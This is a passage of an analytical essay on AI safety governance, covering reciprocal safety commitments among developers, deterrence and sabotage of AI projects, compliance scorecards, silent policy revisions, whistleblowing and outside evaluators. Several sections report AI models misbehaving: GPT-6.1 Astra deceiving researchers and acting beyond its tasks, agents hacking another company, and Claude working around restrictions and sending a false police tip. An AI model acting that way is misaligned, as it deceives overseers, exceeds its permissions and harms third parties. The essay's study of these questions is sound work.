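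Anthropic used to promise safeguards regardless of what competitors did, though it warned that this might change if they did not follow suit. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The new policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, has not yet arisen. So Anthropic dropped its promise because of a breach it expected rather than one it had seen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

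OpenAI's clause is narrower than the Hague one. Before relaxing safeguards, the company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It can relax safeguards only in the area concerned, so a rival's weak safeguards against hacking would not justify weaker safeguards against biological weapons. Morrow found some weak evidence of similar firewalls between issues in war. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which should prevent two companies from indefinitely lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

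That floor depends on each company seeing the other's safeguards accurately. The Hague clause depended on a public list of members, whereas a developer has to judge a rival's private conduct for itself. Suppose two companies start with equally good safeguards, each sees only 80% of the other's, and each sets its own 5% above what it sees. Both then drop to 84% of the starting level, and after four such rounds they are at about half, each still believing that it is the more careful. OpenAI's promise to publish evidence for its claim is a sensible protection, because the rival could correct a mistake before the next round.

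Google DeepMind's framework treats rivals' weak safeguards as one reason why a release may add little risk, though it makes no explicit promise to match what rivals do. It allows weaker security for a model's files if that security matches what others apply to similar models. It also states that some of its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little danger while the total danger keeps growing.

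None of these clauses is much of a threat. A developer that lowers its safeguards because they no longer help is adapting to the breach rather than punishing it, and the violator loses little more than its cost advantage. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. This is also reciprocity, but unlike retaliation, it leads to better safeguards when a company acts on it.

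### When a breach could win outright

In the earlier illustration, a 6% chance of detection per round was enough to deter cheating, because the violator faced a long future of retaliation. A decisive lead would remove that future. To include it, let w be the chance that a breach wins outright, and let W be the value of the prize, on the same scale as before. A violator that wins escapes punishment. With probability 1 − w it does not win, and it then faces the usual chance q of detection. Restraint therefore holds only if

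T + wW ≤ (1 − w) · q · d/(1 − d).

The left side is the violator's expected gain, and the right side is its expected loss. With T = 0.5 and d = 0.9 as before, the violator loses 9 if retaliation is permanent. If the prize is worth 50, the agreement fails once w passes about 7% when the other side detects half of all breaches, or about 14% when it detects all of them.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. With a prize of 10, the limit at 50% detection rises to about 28%. With a prize of 200, it falls to 2%, and is only about 4% even if detection is certain. Better detection helps in every case but can't remove the problem, because the prospect of being found out doesn't deter a government that expects to win.

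Early detection can also lower w, an effect the formula leaves out. If inspectors notice a forbidden training run in its second week, and other states can stop it, the violator has no chance to win through the breach. A verification system for AI should therefore put more weight on speed than one for gas, where victims usually knew about an attack within hours and the attack rarely decided the war.

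The chance of winning, w, may also grow as AI takes over more of the research. If w is 3% now and doubles every year, an agreement with 50% detection fails after two years, when w reaches 12%, and one with 100% detection fails after three. Either could fail sooner, because if both governments can see that the agreement will break down in a few years, neither has much future cooperation to lose, and d falls.

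Wartime violators tended to break the rules early. An AI agreement faces the same danger, so inspections need to be working when it takes effect. It also faces a later danger as the chance of a decisive lead rises, and this is harder to judge from wars. In Morrow's data, when the first violation came late in a war, the violator was never clearly winning, which is mildly reassuring. But a state about to win a war could usually do so lawfully, while a state close to an AI breakthrough might have to break the agreement to achieve it.

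### How likely a decisive lead is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a large W in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

The pace of progress in 2026 makes this more plausible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to the employees' letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, a modest lead could grow quickly. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when automation makes its research four times as fast. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

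The main evidence on the other side is that rivals follow closely. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper claiming that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, it cited an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers can use more computing power than those figures suggest, because they also have smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres. They remain close to the frontier, so a large advantage in chips has not yet produced a comparable one in models.

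Followers can also copy from the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and less capable American models to distil (use their answers to train new models). If this is right, the leader gives up less by slowing down than it fears. It would also find it harder to make a short lead permanent, unless it first stopped the copying.

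A better model also doesn't by itself give a country power over another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances still matter, and China would react while the United States was trying to use its lead. Bauschard writes that Amodei's claims about the danger of a Chinese lead are asserted more than demonstrated. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's position to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

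Bauschard's question is a good one because W requires a state to turn better AI into lasting power before anyone catches up. That seems unlikely while rivals are so close behind. But in the illustration, the chance of this happening has to stay below about 7%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell 5% from 10%, especially if AI starts to do most of the research.

Governments will also act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. Germany showed restraint partly because it wrongly believed the Allies had nerve agents too. But a mistaken belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest would discourage restraint, and countries could abandon an agreement to pursue an advantage that does not exist.

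This creates an awkward choice for the leading country. Aschenbrenner argues that each month of lead helps safety, because a country in a tight race has no room for caution. Anthropic reasons similarly in its framework, where it promises to slow down while it is clearly ahead. But the chip controls and tighter security that protect a lead also make a decisive lead more likely and leave the rival less able to retaliate. Reciprocity can't make a country with a large lead use its room for caution. Its rivals would have to trust its own policy, and in war the stronger side's restraint has been unreliable.

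### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring states from even trying to gain a decisive lead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, go on to attack power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do much of this, so deterrence doesn't require a treaty or trust.

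The proposal addresses the weakness in ordinary retaliation because rivals sabotage a project before it can win. Suppose a secret project would have a 20% chance of winning outright without sabotage, and rivals can stop two in three such projects. The chance falls to just under 7%, barely within the limit in the illustration. Large data centres are also easier targets than germ laboratories because they are fixed, expensive and hard to hide.

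But a state has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a rival's progress is harder to monitor reliably than the proposal assumes. Noise is much more dangerous here than it was in the quarrel over handcuffs, because a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another's territory. The threshold for an "aggressive attempt to dominate" is also far from clear, since frontier developers routinely try to build models better than everyone else's.

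Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government that thinks its rivals might attack has a reason to show them what its data centres are doing, and fear of sabotage could make it more willing to accept inspectors. That is plausible, but only works if the government believes that openness will protect it. Inspectors would also learn where the chips, power lines and cooling systems are, which is information a saboteur would need.

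The threat may be hard to believe as well. Bombing a data centre in peacetime would be an act of war, and a government might prefer to risk falling behind in AI. Covert sabotage is safer, but it is a poor way to restore restraint. A developer whose training run keeps failing may blame its own engineers, and it has no reason to change its behaviour if it never learns it was being punished. If it does find out, it may see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification devices that could also enforce a rule, including safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any action. Joint approval would reduce the risk of one government shutting down another's chips by mistake, but it would also slow the response.

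In 1981 Israel carried out a preventive attack on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the bombing forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. This is a single case, and the technology was very different. But a developer whose main data centre had been attacked would have similar reasons to spread its chips among smaller, hidden sites, which would be harder for both inspectors and saboteurs to reach.

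## Reputation, professional norms and outside evaluators in AI

A developer that breaks a promise about AI safety may have more to fear from its own customers, staff, investors and regulators than from a rival's retaliation. But these groups can only react if they learn of the breach, and the researchers who have scored AI companies' promises relied mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

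### How well companies have kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights and report their models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

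A score of zero means only that the team found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail helps thieves. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, many of them because they make no such models. All sixteen report what their models can do, which counts as compliance, but they probably would have advertised that without the promise.

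The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty eventually published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026. The pledge carried no penalty for failing to publish one, although a missing document is about the easiest breach to spot.

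The safety frameworks that AI companies have published commit them to less than the documents' length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding standard only partly explains the low scores. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

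The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practices as well as promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The index is not a neutral measure. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised, and on another for answering its survey.

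| Scoring | What it covers | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments, 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments, 16 companies | Anthropic, B- | Not given | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Contents of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, 9 companies | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

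Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead most of these rankings. They may be more careful than other companies, but they also publish more, and public rankings can't easily separate greater care from greater disclosure.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions from seven developers and looked for changes to what each company had promised. Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and if those count as changes, just under half of all changes were for the worse.

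Eight of the twelve revisions came with the company's own account of what it had changed. Those accounts omitted 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to identify them precisely. Companies failed to clearly mention 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up text showing every edit, but it did not do so for its largest revision, which dropped its unconditional promise of safeguards.

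Claude models did much of the coding and all of the checks on it, and no other person scored the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The texts are mostly public, so anyone patient enough to compare them can find the changes, but few customers or journalists will. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for any material change within thirty days. The share of changes without clear mention was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. That is too few revisions to show that the law failed, but there is no sign that it helped.

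*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the underlying problem: the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

### Who could punish a company

Even a very public retreat seems to have done little damage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that several leading companies weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work in the first half of 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index objected, and one wrote of a "moving goalpost". Yet Anthropic's overall score slipped only from 2.67 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The new framework is fuller in other respects, so the grade may be fair. But a company that drops its central promise and still gets a better grade for its safety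 framework has little reason to worry about the next index.

Seven of the eight companies in both editions of the index scored lower in 2026. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so the small drops are not evidence that the companies got worse, and they might have done worse without the index. Only Meta clearly improved. It published a much fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States could explain that as well as embarrassment could.

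Customers will drop a model that deletes their files, but they have less reason to react when a developer skips testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, because that mostly endangers others. Investors worry about lawsuits and fines, but California fines a developer at most $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

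Public embarrassment has led to some easy reforms. In 2025 unauthorised changes to the instructions behind xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to censor political criticism and later to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and promising regular updates. By June 2026 it had not updated them for six months.

Staff probably have more influence, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings especially when the ratings affect hiring or relations with regulators. In 2024 OpenAI gave up exit agreements that threatened the equity of former employees who criticised it, after the press exposed the terms and staff protested. OpenAI changed its conduct in this case on a matter that affected employees personally.

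Governments have the most power over developers, and they don't always use it to reward restraint. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then urged their employers to keep the same limits. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A developer watching this would learn that it can lose a contract to a rival by keeping a promise.

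### A shelved model and a disclosure

On the Future of Life Institute's web page for the 2026 index, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release new systems even if these were demonstrably unsafe. Two months later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, as *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

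The decision is evidence against the bleakest view of voluntary standards, but fear for OpenAI's reputation is only one possible reason for it. The model's main selling point was supposed to be that it could work without human help, and few customers would want an unsupervised agent that ignores limits. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because it had other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI revealed in July, had also been a recent scare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Another such incident could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws.

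The people who made the decision may also have thought the release was wrong. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, and they can't tell from a cancelled release whether OpenAI kept using the model internally. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted but that endangered other people, when a rival was about to release something similar.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

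State law probably did not force this disclosure, since most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death or injury. Anthropic may have wanted to be known for candour. But the websites' owners had their own records and might eventually have traced the activity to Anthropic, and a company is usually better off disclosing an incident before others discover it. OpenAI's disclosure in July had also made silence harder to defend.

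Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in telling them unacceptable. The complaint was fair, but it shows why relying on reputation is difficult. A company that reports its own mistakes gets bad press it might have avoided by hiding them. Outsiders don't know how many similar incidents other developers have kept to themselves. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

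### AI research as a profession

Armies restrain soldiers partly by controlling who joins and who gets promoted, teaching a code, building a shared identity and punishing offenders. AI researchers are subject to much less of this.

| Condition | Army officers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The state selects, trains and commissions them, and can expel them | Companies hire whom they like, and a dismissed researcher can join a rival |
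| Code | Treaties, manuals and rules of engagement | No code that binds the whole field; each company writes its own framework |
| Identity | Years of shared training and military life | Friendships and common concerns across companies, but no common training in restraint |
| Sanctions | Loss of rank, dismissal, court-martial | Dismissal by the employer, or a poor reputation among colleagues |
| Refusing or reporting | A duty to refuse plainly criminal orders and, for commanders, to report crimes | No general duty; some legal protection for reporting |

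The best evidence of a shared identity is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from people at companies building frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Amodei signed on the first day, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

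So many signatures from competing companies suggest that a norm of caution is spreading among AI lab employees, but signing was fairly safe. OpenAI backed the letter in a company statement (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), so its employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer. The signatories also asked the government to act and did not promise to refuse any task themselves, which makes sense if each of them expects a colleague or a rival to do whatever they refuse. The earlier letter against loosening military limits had fewer signatures, but it is better evidence of professional independence because its signatories opposed deals that their employers were reportedly seeking.

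California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect some employees who report to the authorities. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. California requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach has some protection.

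The protection is narrow. California's law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but an engineer on another team may notice a problem first. These provisions also don't protect someone who refuses to work on a dangerous model. If a company has replaced a firm promise to act with a statement that it "may consider" acting, an employee may have no violation to report.

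Company policies fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute scored them from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as anonymous channels and exceptions to confidentiality agreements. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five companies got more than 1.0. A missing policy and an unpublished one both score zero, which probably makes some companies look worse than they are. No company got any points for checking whether an employee suffers retaliation after an investigation ends.

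A company's practice can differ from its policy. Meta is holding a former director, who wrote a memoir about her time there, to an agreement not to criticise the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. A DeepMind engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. Even if employees can't know who is right in such disputes, they can see that speaking up may get them fined or dismissed.

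### When AI systems do the research

All of this depends on people doing the work. As an invented example, suppose 100 employees know about a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI agents replace most of the team and only five people know, that chance falls to about 10%. A company could therefore lose most of its potential whistleblowers without any change in its culture. Researchers would also lose much of their power to slow a project by refusing to work on it.

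Developers might train the agents themselves to refuse or report, and some of this training resembles a code of professional conduct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have, lets Claude refuse morally abhorrent instructions, even from Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out whose instructions take priority and makes human control one of its fixed principles. The two approaches resemble the two sides of the ICRC's dispute over training soldiers. Anthropic puts more weight on good judgment and values, as Terry and McQuinn did, while OpenAI puts more on rules and a chain of command.

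An agent with firm principles could be a better witness than a frightened employee. But copies of the same model will tend to make the same choice, so a thousand agents may be little more likely to produce a report than one. The company also writes the principles and can retrain a model that objects, a power no army has over its officers. The training is not yet dependable either. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived the researchers testing it, and Claude worked around restrictions it should have respected. An agent that reports suspected crimes to outsiders on its own initiative could also do harm when it is wrong, as the false murder tip suggests.

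### Evaluators compared with the Red Cross

If employees can't be relied on to report breaches, outside evaluators could look for them. METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models from several developers. The table compares them with the ICRC in its strongest role, visiting prisoners of war.

| | ICRC | METR | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every camp, with private interviews | Whatever a developer agrees to provide | Whatever a developer agrees to provide |
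| Consent | States gave it in advance by treaty | The developer can refuse or withdraw it | The developer can refuse or withdraw it |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | Mostly donations | The British government |
| Confidentiality | Reports go privately to the captor | Agreements protect developers' secrets | Agreements protect developers' secrets |
| Publication | Rarely, under four published conditions | Often, within the limits of its agreements | Some results, at its own and developers' discretion |

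METR's work inside OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how much access a developer can give when it wants to. But developers can change their minds. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the next version left this to the company's discretion, and that OpenAI did not include this among the twelve changes it listed. Access has also varied between companies. By the end of 2024, only two of the sixteen companies in the White House scheme, OpenAI and Anthropic, had given the American government's testing institute access to their models through formal agreements.

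A developer that controls access can also influence what an evaluator publishes. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The review may have removed only confidential information, but readers could not verify that. The ICRC faces a milder version of this problem, because a captor can expel ICRC delegates but has no right to edit what they write.

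An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may also worry about losing the next contract. Donations and public money reduce that worry, although donors and governments have aims of their own. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous third-party assessment of companies' safety and security. They come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, so many of the people who might do this work already want to do more of it.

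### Whether American and Chinese developers trust the same body

No existing evaluator seems to have the trust of both American and Chinese developers. METR is American, and Britain is a close ally of the United States. A Chinese company that opened its models to METR or a British evaluator would have reason to fear that its secrets would reach Washington, and an American company would have similar fears about a Chinese institute and Beijing. Switzerland's neutrality helped the ICRC gain the trust of opposing sides, but the ICRC has no experience of testing AI models.

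The Future of Life Institute comes closest in one respect, because it grades companies from both countries. Its panel includes Yi Zeng, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, alongside American, British and Canadian academics. It also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by Western publication habits. Z.ai answered its survey except for the questions on whistleblowing. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply. Answering a questionnaire is a much smaller concession than opening a data centre to outsiders, but it suggests that at least one Chinese developer will deal with a mixed panel.

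### Private reports and public scores

The ICRC gains access by keeping what it finds confidential, and an AI evaluator could make the same bargain. Some matters can hardly be checked any other way. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. An evaluator inside the company could examine those protections and keep the details confidential, since publishing them would help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

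Public scores let customers, employees and legislators compare companies, and anyone can compile them without asking permission. But they measure what a company has written more than what it does, so a company can raise its score by writing more. A confidential report will change little if the company's leaders already know about the danger and have decided to accept it, as the ICRC found in places where abuse was policy.

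An evaluator could keep the technical details secret but always publish which model it tested, how long it had, what access the company refused and whether the company fixed the serious problems. Like the ICRC, it could also announce in advance when it would speak out, for instance if a company released a model with a known and dangerous fault. The evaluator would need to get these terms into its contract before starting work, since it would have little power to demand them after finding something embarrassing. The contract could also copy the ICRC's ban on publishing extracts from reports.

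A rival government needs a different kind of evidence. If China wanted to know whether an American company had waited 90 days before using a new model for research, a score based on published documents would not settle the question, and China would never see a confidential report. A joint team could send both governments a yes or no, much as the ICRC's lists name living prisoners without describing the camps. But neither government could rely on a yes if the company could prevent the team from sending a no.
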